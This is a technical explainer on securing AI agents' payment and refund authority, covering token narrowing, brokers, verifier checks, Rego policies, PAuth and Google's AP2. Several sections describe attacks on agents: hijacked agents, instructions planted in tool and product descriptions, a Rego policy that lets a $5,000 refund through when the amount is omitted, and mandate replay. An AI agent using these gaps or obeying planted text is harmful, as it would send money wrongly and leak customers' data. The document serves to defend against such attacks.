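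Attenuation is especially useful with the outside support firm. If the retailer kept the original credential and gave the firm a copy limited to $100 per refund, the firm could narrow it further for each of its agents but could never raise the limit. The retailer could also give a third company's tool server a narrowed copy as its credential for the payment provider, so an intruder on that server would find no token for larger refunds.

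Narrowing a token limits access only if the receiving server checks it. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) examined 7,973 live tool servers and found that over 40% offered tools without authentication.

### A broker that issues the narrower tokens

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examines what an agent could do if an attacker completely controlled its model's output. It sets out eight requirements for containing such an agent, including narrower authority at each delegation, tokens tied to their holder, quick cancellation and checks outside the model.

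They then compared four widely used systems by running a scripted agent in LangGraph, inspecting the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and reading the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol. By default, the three agent frameworks met none of the requirements. This agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's audit, which also covered LangGraph. The protocol fully met the requirement for short-lived tokens and partly met several others, but had no way to narrow authority at each delegation.

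Dantuluri and Sundi also rated nine standards, and none met all eight requirements. Only Macaroons and Biscuit got full marks for both narrowing authority and tracing it to the original grant. Neither replaces keys automatically, and both only partly tie a token to its holder. These ratings depend on the researchers' reading of each specification. The paper's two tables give the Model Context Protocol different ratings for key replacement, cancellation and audit records, so small differences between ratings mean little.

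Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker, a service that sits between agents and their tools. When an agent delegates a task, the broker issues a new short-lived token that permits only that task and works only for the receiving agent. Every tool call passes through the broker, which checks the token and its conditions. Unlike a macaroon's holder, an agent can't narrow a token itself and has to ask the broker, much as a client asks an authorization server for a token exchange. This lets the broker record each delegation and cancel it later.

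The broker blocked all four kinds of attack that succeeded against a runtime with one broad, shared credential, and it withstood 11 attacks on its own design. It also rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens. This result mainly shows that the code has no gross error in how it reads or checks tokens. It is weak evidence of the design's strength, because a laptop could not make enough attempts to have a realistic chance of guessing a properly computed authentication code.

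Dantuluri and Sundi also measured how much a compromised sub-agent could reach in 2,000 randomly generated scenarios. The environment contained 8,100 possible actions, each pairing a tool with a resource. With the shared credential, the sub-agent could reach all 8,100 in every scenario. With the broker, it could reach only the actions in its assigned task, 1.5 on average. The ratio of 5,400 to 1 depends on the sizes of the environment and the tasks, both of which the researchers chose. A more useful result is that, with the broker, the sub-agent's reach did not grow with the environment. Likewise, a sub-agent limited to charge 4417 can reach one charge whether the retailer has 10,000 or a million.

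Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code. They tested the broker in a synthetic environment with no live model, and have not yet connected it to the frameworks they examined. They also assume that the broker and the system that identifies agents work correctly. This assumption matters because, in one of their tests, a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the identity of the agent it belonged to.

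## How should the provider's verifier treat what the operator tells it?

Suppose the payment provider issues refund tokens, and the retailer's token carries its limits of $100 per refund and $2,000 per day. The refund agent has given a sub-agent a copy that also includes the kettle's charge number, 4417. The sub-agent sends this token with a request to refund $60, and the provider's verifier has to decide whether to pay.

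### The checks, in order

*Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) lists the checks an API should run on an agent's token and requires the API to refuse the request if any mandatory check fails. The list below is similar but in a slightly different order.

1. Look up the token's issuer in the provider's own list of accepted issuers. If the verifier instead fetched a key from whatever address the token named, an attacker could run his own authorization server and sign himself a $5,000 limit.
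2. Check the signature with the key on file for that issuer. This catches anyone who changed the limit from 100 to 5,000 after the server issued the token.
3. Confirm that the token names this service as its audience. Otherwise, an intruder at a shipping-label service could reuse the tokens that agents send there.
4. Confirm that the sender holds the key the token is tied to. This stops a thief who copied only the token.
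5. Compare the expiry time with the provider's own clock, since a sender could misstate the time. Cruz tolerates up to five minutes of difference between clocks, so a token that expires at 10:00 may work until 10:05.
6. Check whether anyone has cancelled the token. Otherwise, a cancelled token would keep working until it expired. Cruz allows 60 seconds for a cancellation to take effect at every server.
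7. Collect every limit in the delegation chain, here $100, $2,000 and charge 4417. A verifier that read only the newest limit would restrict the sub-agent to one charge but lose the $100 ceiling.
8. Add the provider's own rules, such as refunding no more than remains on the charge. These still protect the provider if the retailer approves a token that is far too broad.
9. Work out exactly which refund the payment system would carry out, and compare it with all of these conditions. If the request omits the amount, the verifier must first fill in the whole remaining balance. Otherwise, it could approve a request with no amount and pay $5,000.

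The verifier treats a check it can't finish as a failed check. For example, if it can't reach the list of cancelled tokens, it refuses the refund. This makes the retailer's refunds depend on that list being available, but skipping the check would let an attacker use a cancelled token by taking the list offline.

The verifier needs the issuer's key to check the signature, and it can't rely on anything in the token until the signature passes. The order of the next four checks matters less, because failing any of them leads to the same refusal. The comparison with the actual refund comes last so that only an otherwise valid request can change the daily total.

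Many agents still use credentials that give a verifier little to check. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure of 45.6% for the share of organisations that run agents on shared API keys. With a shared key, as with the retailer's original key, the provider can apply only its own rules and the key's permissions.

### Who can vouch for each fact

The first six checks establish that the token is genuine and the sender may use it, but not that every statement in the token or the request is true. Whether the verifier can trust a statement depends on where it came from.

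| Source of the fact | Examples for a refund | What it takes to deceive the provider |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own records | Amount, charge, remaining balance, refunds already made today, current time | Tampering with the provider's systems |
| A third party's signature | An identity provider's record that an employee signed in | A dishonest or mistaken signer, or a stolen signing key |
| The operator's assertion | The purpose of the refund, a manager's approval, the model that ran | Entering a different value |

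Whether a signer counts as a third party depends on who the operator is. The retailer's returns desk is a third party if an outside support firm runs the agent, but not if the retailer runs it. A signed fact can also go out of date. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recommends setting a maximum age for records of a user's consent, because an agent may still be relying on one long after the user gave it.

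Signing an operator's assertion doesn't verify it. Cruz's tokens can name the agent's model and the purpose of its task. The authorization server signs both, but it may have learned them from the operator. If so, its signature shows only that it included them in the token. Cruz requires the API to refuse any model on its deny list, but an operator that uses a banned model could name a different one. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model's published description gives no cryptographic guarantee about the model deployed.

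A false assertion can satisfy a rule without causing any error. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rego Policy Language for OAuth 2.0 Authorization*, propose carrying policies in tokens as Rego, a language for writing rules that a program called a policy engine evaluates. The client can attach a `context` object to its authorization request, and the draft recommends that the API make this object available to the policy as `input.context`. Suppose a policy allows refunds of any size once a manager has approved:

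```rego
allow if {
  input.action == "refund"
  input.context.manager_approved == true
}
```

A dishonest support firm can set `manager_approved` to true when it requests the token. The engine then finds both conditions met and allows the $5,000 refund. Because the firm sets this value before the refund exists, one false value covers every later refund made with that token.

A provider can still safely use an operator's assertions if they can only reduce what the provider allows. Zhou and Zhang draw a similar distinction between information that informs a decision and information that grants authority. For example, the provider might cap every refund at $100 and lower the cap to $20 when the operator labels the refund as part of a scheduled job. If the operator mislabels a scheduled refund, the cap stays at $100, so the provider should rely only on the $100 limit.

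To rely on a manager's approval, the provider needs evidence that the agent's software can't produce. It could ask her on its own approval page, or require a signature from a key that only she holds. The approval should also cover the exact operation. Zhou and Zhang's SUDP system ties a user's approval to a standard description of an operation. A separate service holds the credential and carries out only the operation that matches that description. If the manager approved a $400 refund on charge 4417, the agent could not use her approval to refund $5,000 on another charge.

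Cruz solves part of this problem by putting the approval requirement in the signed token, where the agent can't remove it. The API must then refuse to complete the action without approval. Cruz leaves the approval process to other systems, so the provider still has to decide what evidence of approval it will accept.

### What remote attestation of the operator's gate would prove

The provider cannot directly check whether the retailer runs the gate it describes, but remote attestation could give the provider some evidence. In a typical design, the retailer runs the gate in a protected area of a processor. The hardware computes a hash of the software it loads there and signs the hash together with a fresh random number from the provider. The provider checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a gate it has reviewed.

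A match shows that genuine hardware loaded that particular software, and the random number shows that the report is recent. The match doesn't show that the software is free of bugs, and it may not cover the policy. If the gate reads its ceiling from a separate file that the hash doesn't include, someone could raise the ceiling from $100 to $5,000 without changing the hash.

Attestation alone also doesn't show that every refund passes through the gate, because an old script with a copy of the API key could still call the provider directly. The provider can close this gap by issuing a token that works only with a private key created inside the protected area. As long as that private key can't leave the hardware and no broader credential remains in use, the provider has evidence that refund requests can come only from the attested gate.

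Even then, a gate can only check the information it receives. If the retailer's order system wrongly records the kettle as returned, a gate that works correctly will still approve the refund. If the model runs at another company, attesting the gate doesn't prove which model answered. Similarly, Otsuka and colleagues write that attested identities for running software authenticate "the container and not the content". They add that models can produce different outputs from the same input, so proving which agent is running doesn't guarantee what it will do next.

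Cruz's example token reduces all this to an `attested` field set to true. The field doesn't show which software the hardware measured, whether the measurement covered the policy, or when it took place. A provider that relies on the field trusts the authorization server to have checked these things.

For the $100 limit, attestation seems like a lot of work for little benefit. The provider already has the amount and can check it against the limit, whereas attestation would require the provider to review the gate's code again after every update. Attestation makes more sense for checks the provider can't run, such as whether the gate consulted the returns desk.

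### When the verifier doesn't recognise a limit

If the retailer adds a limit that the provider's software doesn't recognise, the result depends on the format.

| Where the retailer puts the $100 limit | What happens if the software doesn't recognise it | Result for a $5,000 refund |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary field in a JSON Web Token | The verifier ignores the field | Paid, if nothing else forbids it |
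| A Rich Authorization Requests entry | The authorization server refuses the client's request | No token, so no refund |
| A macaroon caveat | The verifier can't confirm the condition and refuses | Refused |

The JSON Web Token standard, RFC 7519, requires software to ignore ordinary fields it doesn't understand, unless an application specifies otherwise. This lets an issuer add a display name without breaking older software, but it is dangerous for a new spending limit, which older software would also ignore.

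Rich Authorization Requests provide less protection than the table might suggest, because the refusal happens at the authorization server. After accepting the entry, that server writes it into an ordinary token field, `authorization_details`. An older API server that doesn't know this field may ignore it, check only the token's scope and pay the $5,000. The authorization server should therefore issue such a token only for an API known to enforce the entry. Liu and colleagues note that an API can publish the entry types it supports, which a client can check before requesting a token.

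Cruz's limits are also new fields in a JSON Web Token, so software that doesn't implement his draft may ignore all of them. Software that does implement it must enforce every constraint on the permission it uses, which implies that it should refuse a request if it doesn't recognise one of them. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) adds no new token fields, so a verifier is less likely to ignore part of the token, but the retailer would still need an existing field, or a record at the provider, to hold its $100 ceiling.

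### Agent Operation Authorization: a policy the client writes as code

*Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026) proposes letting the token carry a small program that tests each request, so that the provider doesn't have to define a new field for every limit. Its example begins with a user who asks an agent to add something cheap to her shopping cart on the night of 11 November.

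1. The agent turns her words into a Rego policy that allows transactions of up to $50. It signs the proposal and sends it to the authorization server.
2. The authorization server checks the proposal and shows her a sentence describing the operation.
3. She approves. The server stores the policy and issues a token containing the policy's identifier and a signed record of what she saw and clicked.
4. The agent presents the token to the shop's API, which runs the policy against each request.

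In the refund example, the retailer's runtime would write the policy, the finance manager would approve it through the authorization server, and the payment provider would run it. The draft treats the language model as untrusted but assumes the agent's program is trustworthy. The payment provider can't verify that assumption across the trust boundary, and it would be false if a dishonest support firm wrote the program.

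The signed record proves which sentence the user saw, but not that the policy code matches it. In the draft's example, the sentence mentions adding items to a cart, while the code tests only whether the amount is at most $50. If the shop had no other rule, the code would also allow a $50 purchase.

The Rego draft of June 2026, which has the same two lead authors, describes the checks in more detail. The client sends its code along with plain fields that list the permitted actions and locations. The draft lets the authorization server approve a request from the plain fields without parsing the code, but elsewhere requires it to check the code's syntax. None of the plain fields holds an amount, so a server that relied on them could not tell a refund policy capped at $100 from one capped at $5,000.

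Reading the code may not be enough either. Liu and colleagues warn that a malicious agent could submit a policy that looks strict but isn't. The following one looks like a $100 limit:

```rego
package agent

default allow = false

allow if {
  input.action == "refund"
  not input.amount > 100
}
```

The policy allows a $60 refund and refuses a $5,000 one. But if the request omits the amount, the engine has nothing to compare with 100, and `not` turns the missing result into a success. The policy then allows the request, and the provider refunds the whole $5,000 charge. The policy would refuse the same request if the condition were written as `input.amount <= 100`, or if the verifier filled in the missing amount before running the policy, as in the last of its checks.

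The provider's own rules must therefore apply alongside the submitted policy. Let B be the requests that the provider's rules accept for this account, and R the requests that the submitted policy allows. If the verifier requires both to approve, the set P of requests it accepts is

P = B ∩ R.

A client that submits a policy allowing everything then gets only B. If the provider ran only the submitted policy, P would equal R, and the client would be setting its own permissions. The July framework describes OAuth scopes as an outer boundary but also gives the policy precedence over them. A provider can avoid deciding which prevails by allowing a request only when the scope, the policy and its own rules all permit it.

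When an agent delegates by exchanging its token for one with a new policy, the authorization server should check that the new policy allows no more than the old one. The June draft notes that no general procedure can do this for every pair of Rego policies, and suggests comparing the plain fields as an approximation. A verifier can avoid the comparison by running every policy in the chain and requiring all of them to allow the refund. Even if the sub-agent's policy permitted a $5,000 refund, the refund agent's $100 policy would still block it. This works much like a list of caveats, but the token or the authorization server must keep the earlier policies available.

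Accepting code from clients also exposes the provider to attack. A policy could tie up the engine with a slow text search or try to call an outside address. The June draft requires providers to run policies in isolation, limit their running time and block such calls. If the engine fails or returns no result, the provider must refuse the request.

### AAP: limits with fixed meanings

Cruz's profile expresses limits as data. The operator registers what the agent may do, and the authorization server writes the permitted actions and their constraints into the token. The API's own software enforces each constraint as the draft defines it.

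| | Liu and colleagues | Cruz |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the limits | Rego code | Named fields with fixed meanings |
| Who proposes them | The client | The operator, when it registers the agent |
| Who approves them | The authorization server, with the user's consent where required | The authorization server, under its policy for that agent |
| Who enforces them | The provider's policy engine | The provider's own software |
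| A $100 ceiling | Possible if the provider supplies the amount to the policy | Needs an added constraint |
| What the agent learns from a refusal | Which conditions a new token must meet | Only a general error |

Fixed fields are easier to check because a server can compare a $60 ceiling with a $100 one without running a stranger's code. But Cruz's standard constraints cover matters such as request counts, web domains, times and data sizes, not sums of money, so the retailer and the provider would have to agree on an extra constraint for the $100 limit.

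Even fixed fields can be ambiguous enough that two careful providers could implement them differently. Suppose a token contains two entries for refunds, the first capped at $100 and the second at $5,000. Cruz states that a request may proceed if any matching entry grants it, which would allow a $5,000 refund. But he also states that the API uses the first match, which could mean that the $100 entry applies and the refund fails.

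The two designs also treat refusals differently. The June Rego draft has the API return the conditions a new token would need to meet, so that an agent can request one. This helps an honest agent recover, but it could lead to repeated requests for broader authority. Cruz has the API return a general error and keep the details in its own log, which reveals less but makes it harder for a developer to fix a legitimate call.

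Neither design is a standard. Agent Operation Authorization and AAP are both individual drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes the OAuth standards. Revision 02 of Agent Operation Authorization, by Liu and colleagues, dates from March 2026 and expires on 17 September 2026. The Rego draft, also an individual submission, expires on 11 December. Cruz last revised AAP in February 2026, and it has since expired and been archived. A payment provider could borrow ideas from either design but can't assume that other companies' software will support them.

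### Why the daily limit needs one shared counter

The verifier can check the $100 limit from a single request, but to check the $2,000 daily limit it also needs the day's running total. If two of the provider's servers count separately, each could let through $2,000, for a total of $4,000, just as two copies of the retailer's gate could.

Sharing the total isn't sufficient if two servers can read it at the same moment. Suppose the agent has refunded $1,940 today and two $60 requests arrive together at different servers. Each server reads $1,940, calculates a new total of $2,000 and pays. The real total is now $2,060. The check and the addition have to happen as one step, which a database can do with a single conditional command (amounts in cents):

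```sql
UPDATE daily_refunds
SET total = total + 6000
WHERE grant_id = 'refund-agent'
  AND day = '2026-10-07'
  AND total + 6000 <= 200000;
```

If the command changes one row, the server has reserved the $60 and may pay it. If it changes none, the server refuses the request. When the command runs for the second of the two requests, the total is already $2,000, so that request fails. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar condition in Bounded Agents, a system that tracks an agent's budget and whose guarantee assumes that it admits actions one at a time.

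A refund can also fail after the server reserves the money. The server can release the reservation if it confirms that no refund went out. If the connection drops and the outcome is unclear, it should keep the reservation until it can confirm the outcome. It should also recognise a retry by its idempotency key so that the same refund doesn't count twice.

Instead of using a shared counter, the provider could give each of two servers a fixed allowance of $1,000. Together they could never refund more than $2,000, but one might refuse a legitimate refund while the other still had some of its allowance left.

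The counter also has to cover the retailer's whole grant, including every token and sub-agent derived from it. Cruz wants servers to share their counts, but he counts requests separately for each token and recommends that tokens permitting high-risk changes last five minutes, so an agent could get a fresh allowance every five minutes. Counting requests is also a poor substitute for counting money. If the retailer approximated its daily limit by allowing 20 requests a day of up to $100 each, 20 refunds of $60 would use up the allowance after only $1,200.

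The two sides also have to agree on when a day begins. In Cruz's draft, daily counts reset at midnight UTC, which is 8 p.m. in New York in October. Even with a correct shared counter, an agent there could refund $2,000 just before 8 p.m. and another $2,000 just after. If the provider instead added up the refunds from the previous 24 hours at every request, the second $2,000 would fail.

A provider's counter covers only its own service. If the retailer used two payment providers and gave each a $2,000 daily limit, its agent could again refund $4,000, and neither provider would see anything wrong. To hold the combined total to $2,000, the retailer would have to split the limit between them or have both confirm each refund with a shared counting service before issuing it.

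## Can the provider check that a call fits the user's task?

Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle asks for her $60, and the refund agent instead refunds $99 on a stranger's order. The amount is below $100, the day's total is below $2,000 and the retailer's token covers refunds. The payment provider's verifier would approve this refund unless someone had first tied the token to charge 4417.

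### A standing limit and authority for one task

The $100 ceiling is a standing limit that applies to every refund the agent makes, whatever the customer asked for. Authority for one task covers only the calls that the task needs, here a $60 refund on charge 4417. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an agent whose spending limit is $500. If the user tells the agent to pay $100, it can still pay $499 without exceeding the limit.

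In the contest data behind the Open Agent Passport benchmark, one policy level set a standing limit that allowed payments to one approved recipient. At that level, 809 of the 1,293 messages led all 14 models to request a payment, and the money went to that recipient each time. Uchibeke does not count these payments as failures, because the policy allowed them, but notes that a permitted payment is not evidence that the task was legitimate.

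One response is to make the permission as specific as the task. A Rich Authorization Requests entry could name charge 4417 and $60, but the client would need a new entry for every refund. It would also need to know each value in advance, which is impossible if another company supplies the value partway through the task. The operator could instead ask the user to confirm every call, but Sharma and colleagues expect tired users to switch on automatic approval.

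### How PAuth derives the expected call

Sharma and colleagues propose a system called PAuth (Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization), in which a user who submits a task authorises only the calls needed to carry it out. Each provider works out for itself which calls those are, rather than relying on the agent, because the design assumes that an attacker may control the agent.

The paper's main example is the task "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account". The Citi balance is what the user owes on her credit card, and the Chase account is her bank account.

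1. The user reviews the task and signs its text, so the agent can't change the wording. The agent's software sends the signed text to Citi and Chase, with a description of the tools that each company offers.
2. A language model at Chase translates the task into a short program. Nobody runs this program. Chase uses it only to work out which call to expect.
3. Ordinary code extracts the call that Chase should receive, along with everything that determines its values. Sharma and colleagues call the result a natural-language slice. Citi does the same and expects a request for the balance.
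4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 in an envelope, a signed record that pairs the number with its source.
5. The agent asks Chase to pay $100 to Citi and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, divides 400 by 4 and compares the result with the request. They match, so Chase makes the payment.

The slice that Chase derives in the third step is a single line:

```
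Chase.transfer(USER_ID, CITI_ID, Citi.getBalance(USER_ID) / 4)
```

The comparison fails if the agent requests $101, or if it requests $100 but names a different recipient. Without the envelope, a hijacked agent could report a false balance of $2,000 and pay $500.

A slice can also contain conditions. In a second version of the task, the user wants to pay a quarter of the balance only if it is over $1,000. The slice then permits a payment of $300 if the balance is $1,200, and no payment if it is $400.

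When a call doesn't match, Chase asks the user about that exact payment, for example whether she wants to send $101 to Citi. PAuth therefore never refuses a call on its own, and a user who approves the payment without reading the question loses the protection. But she sees more detail than on an OAuth consent page, where she would only decide whether the agent may make transfers.

### Applying PAuth to the kettle

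For the refund agent, an employee at the retailer could sign the task "refund the price of the kettle on order 881". The payment provider would derive a refund whose charge and amount come from the retailer's order system. That system would return an envelope containing charge 4417 and $60. The $99 refund on a stranger's order would match neither value, and the provider would ask the employee about it.

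Someone with authority over the retailer's money still has to sign each task. A customer's signature would show what she asked for, but not that the retailer had agreed to pay. When no employee is on duty, the agent has to wait or work within its standing limits.

PAuth also can't check conditions that need judgement. If a task depends on a language model's reading of a file, the slice contains a placeholder that no actual value can match, so the provider always asks the user. It would presumably also ask the user about a task like "Refund her if the photograph shows a crack".

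The retailer could get much of the benefit more simply. If its returns desk signed a statement with the charge number and the amount, as a macaroon's third-party caveat allows, the provider would only have to compare two fields and would not need a language model. PAuth seems more useful when the right value depends on data from several companies, as in the Citi example.

### What AuthBench tested

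To test PAuth, Sharma and colleagues built AuthBench, a set of 100 legitimate tasks and 634 adversarial calls. Four of its five suites come from AgentDojo. The researchers added the fifth, Shopping, in which payments depend on data from both a shop and a bank.

| Suite | Legitimate tasks | Adversarial calls |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 16 | 52 |
| Slack | 19 | 73 |
| Workspace | 40 | 205 |
| Travel | 20 | 200 |
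| Shopping | 5 | 104 |
| Total | 100 | 634 |

For each task, the researchers first replayed the correct sequence of calls. They then sent adversarial calls that changed a payment's amount or recipient, used a tool the task didn't need, or skipped a condition. PAuth accepted the correct calls for all 100 tasks without asking the user anything, and it stopped all 634 adversarial calls. Many of the tasks would be tedious to approve by hand, since 44 needed at least three calls and 26 needed at least five.

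PAuth's perfect score on legitimate tasks depends on how the researchers worded them. In the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks went through without a question. The other 29 left out a value or referred to something stored elsewhere, and the researchers rewrote them. For example, they changed "check and update my rent payment" to include the new rent of 1,200. Real users write both kinds of request, so 71% may be the better guide to how often PAuth would work without interrupting them, though neither figure comes from observing users.

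The 634 stopped calls, like the 600 attacks on the Agent Identity Protocol, mostly test the same few simple checks, so they are weaker evidence than 634 independent tests would be. The uncertain step is translating the task, and the 100 tasks give at most 100 independent tests of it. Even with no errors in 100 tasks, the true error rate for similar tasks could be as high as 3% (the 95% upper bound).

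GPT-4.1 did most of the translations. Three other models also made no mistakes on the subsets they translated. Two of the researchers checked the slices for all 100 tasks by hand.

However, one of the published slices looks odd. The user has moved house and asks the bank to redirect her rent to a new landlord. The rule searches her scheduled payments for one that already goes to the new landlord's account. A real user's payment would normally still name the old landlord, so the search would find nothing and the bank would have to ask her. The mock account may have contained data that made the rule work. The error would be harmless, but a reviewer could easily miss a mistake like this.

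The same task asks the agent to refund "that 10.00 I just got from my friend". The slice finds the first incoming payment of exactly 10.00 and permits a payment of that amount to its sender. This is a good use of PAuth because the task doesn't include the friend's account number. But if two friends had each sent 10.00, the rule would permit a refund to the one whose payment came first in the list.

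Sharma and colleagues ran the tests on two platforms and got identical results. In AgentDojo, the tools ran as functions within one program. For OpenClaw, a platform for self-hosted agents, the researchers rebuilt each suite as a separate tool server. The servers exchanged signed envelopes over a network, and the agent needed no changes. The results show that the signatures and envelopes work between separate servers, but they add little evidence about the translations, because both platforms used the same tasks.

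Translation is the main cost. It averaged between $0.002 and $0.038 per task, depending on the model and the suite, and each participating server incurs it separately. A payment provider that received a million tasks a day would spend between $2,000 and $38,000 on them.

### What PAuth takes for granted

PAuth moves the interpretation of the task from the agent to the provider, so its guarantee depends on the provider's model translating the task into a program correctly. The program must follow a restricted grammar. If it doesn't, the server retries up to twice, and authorises nothing if the retries also fail. This check catches malformed programs but not well-formed ones with the wrong meaning.

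Sharma and colleagues argue that a wrong translation would usually cause an unnecessary question, not a wrong payment. A wrong payment goes through only if the mistranslated rule happens to match it, which is unlikely when there are so many possible amounts and account numbers. This argument is convincing when an attacker wants money sent to his own account, but less so when an honest agent makes a mistake, because the agent and the provider may use similar models and misread an instruction in the same way.

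They also argue that the provider's model is immune to prompt injection because it has no access to outside data. But the model reads descriptions of the tools on every connected server. A malicious server could try to plant instructions in those descriptions, and the restricted grammar would not necessarily prevent a wrong rule.

The user has to write a clear task and review it before signing. The agent can help by filling in missing details. Suppose she asks it to email the third address in her contacts file. The agent can look up the address, put it in the task and highlight it for her approval. If an attacker had altered the file, she would have to notice the wrong address herself, because every provider would accept the signed task as her instruction.

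Each server must also report its own data accurately. If Citi falsely reported a balance of $800, Chase would correctly compute a payment of $200 from that figure. False data in the retailer's order system could likewise lead to wrong refunds. Relying on that system is reasonable when the retailer runs it, since the retailer would only be misstating how much of its own money to pay. If the outside support firm ran it, the firm could sign an envelope with any charge and any amount.

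Even correct data can change during the task. The Citi balance might rise between the lookup and the payment, and PAuth relies on the servers to lock the value if that matters. It also relies on them to keep sessions separate. Without that separation, an agent could repeat an authorised call in another session. A second full refund of the kettle would fail anyway, because nothing would be left to refund, but a second bank transfer could go through.

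Providers also learn more about the user. Chase has to read the whole task to derive its slice, and in the version Sharma and colleagues built, every connected server receives the task text. If the user added "then email my divorce lawyer" to the payment task, Chase would read that too. Hiding the task from Chase would mean trusting the agent to report it honestly, which PAuth is designed to avoid.

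Each provider decides whether to adopt PAuth, and a server that doesn't adopt it won't enforce its checks. For such servers, Sharma and colleagues suggest a trusted proxy that holds the OAuth tokens and checks calls. If the operator ran this proxy, the checks would be stricter than an operator's usual ones but still under the operator's control, so a dishonest operator could bypass them.

### What the user signs in the Agent Payments Protocol

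In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the user signs structured records, called mandates, that ordinary software can check, so providers don't have to interpret a sentence. Google announced the protocol in September 2025, and the current version is 0.2. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, work on the standard will continue at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards.

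AP2's mandates cover purchases, so suppose the customer now asks a shopping agent to buy her a replacement kettle. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* starts with the case where she is present to approve the purchase. The merchant sends the agent a signed checkout, which lists the items and the total price. The agent then drafts a Checkout Mandate, which authorises the purchase of those items, and a Payment Mandate, which authorises paying the merchant that total. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs without a language model, shows her the details, and she signs both mandates.

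Both mandates contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout. If the agent or a thief tried to use the Payment Mandate for a different basket, the hashes would not match.

| Party | What it receives | What it must check |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Checkout Mandate | The signature, that the checkout is the one it sent, and any limits on merchants and items |
| Credential provider, which supplies the card or other payment details | Payment Mandate | The signature and any limits on amount, payee, payment method and date |
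| Payment network, where it takes part | Payment Mandate | The same as the credential provider |
| Merchant's payment processor | Payment credential | That the credential is for this checkout |

These checks must run in ordinary code, even at a company that otherwise uses a language model to handle messages. The merchant doesn't need to see the customer's spending limit, and the payment network doesn't need to see that she is buying a kettle. This protects her privacy, but it also means that in normal operation no single verifier compares the whole purchase with everything she approved.

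AP2 applies only where companies have adopted it. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) for shopping by agents, AP2's mandates take effect only after both the merchant and the agent's platform declare support.

### When the user is absent

The customer might instead ask the agent to buy a kettle when the price drops, even if she is away at the time. The agent must first tell her how it has interpreted her request. She confirms this, for example with a fingerprint, and signs "open" mandates, which set conditions for a future purchase. They also contain the agent's public key, so only that agent can use them.

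When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs "closed" mandates for that exact purchase with its own key. The verifiers receive the open and closed mandates together and check that the purchase meets her conditions. The merchant can also require her to come back and confirm, for instance if her request didn't name a specific product.

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines only two kinds of condition for the basket: a list of permitted merchants, and a list of acceptable product identifiers with quantities. AP2's *Payment Mandate* adds conditions for the payment, including permitted payees, dates, an amount range and a total budget. In the documentation's example, the user allows the agent to buy one particular shoe from one merchant for up to $200 within an hour. The agent finds the shoe for $199, and the purchase passes.

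If the shoe had cost $120 that morning and the merchant then raised the price to $199, the purchase would still pass. A signed maximum is a standing limit for one purchase, so it leaves the same kind of gap as the retailer's $100 ceiling, though a smaller one. Under PAuth, Chase would accept only the exact amount the task implied.

Like the retailer's daily limit, the budget condition needs a shared running total. The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum for a single payment as a whole number of cents, but its example gives 100.50. One company's software might read this as $100.50, while another's might reject it.

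Repeated use is a more serious problem. A hijacked agent could take one open mandate with a $200 maximum and try to approve two $199 purchases at once. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* tells the agent not to sign a second purchase until it has a receipt showing that the first one failed. But the same document treats the agent as a potential attacker, so this rule can't be the main defence. Credential providers, networks and payment processors may reject the overlapping purchase, but AP2 doesn't require them to. The $200 maximum therefore limits the total spent under the mandate only if one of these companies tracks which mandates the agent has already used.

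### What remains the agent's interpretation

AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection. Its signed conditions are meant to limit how much damage the agent can do by choosing badly, not to ensure that it chooses well. The specification doesn't cover how the agent turns the user's request into those conditions.

Suppose the customer asks for "a quiet kettle that will last". The agent might list three product identifiers and a maximum of $100. The merchant can check that the kettle in the basket is one of the three, but no one checks that any of them is quiet. AP2 defines no condition that can hold her original sentence, so the merchant and the payment network cannot compare the list with it. She has a chance to notice a bad choice on the approval screen, but a product code or name may not tell her much.

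| Question | PAuth | AP2, with the user absent |
|---|---|---|
| Is the amount right? | The provider computes the exact amount from the task | The credential provider, and the network if it takes part, check that it is within the signed range |
| Is the recipient right? | The provider derives the recipient from the task | They check the recipient against the signed list, if there is one |
| Is it a permitted product? | The provider checks it if the payment depends on it | The merchant checks the product against the signed list, if there is one |
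| Is the product what the user had in mind? | The provider can check a precise rule, such as "the cheapest one under $80", but a vaguer request should lead to a question | The agent decides, unless the user corrects it before signing |

Both designs require translating the user's sentence into exact conditions. In PAuth, the provider's model does this and depends on the user to write clearly. AP2 has the agent do it and relies on the user to catch the agent's mistakes. For the kettle, providers have less to do under AP2, since they only compare identifiers and amounts. PAuth protects better against a hijacked agent if the user's sentence is precise, because the agent doesn't interpret it.

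### Published tests of AP2

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested how easily planted text could influence an AP2 shopping agent. They built their own version of the system, with all four agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and gave it the same request for basketball shoes each time. When a product description contained hidden instructions, the agent ranked that product first in all 10 trials. In six of them, the ranking clearly contradicted the request. This never happened in 10 trials without hidden instructions.

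Another 10 trials tested whether a malicious user could obtain another customer's data. The system disclosed the data in two trials and partly attempted to in three more. All the signatures remained valid because the attacks affected what the agents did before anyone signed.

With only 10 trials per condition, a result of two in 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Debi and colleagues also measured which product came first in the ranking, not which one a person bought. They used the version of the protocol in which the user is present, so she would have seen the basket and could have rejected it.

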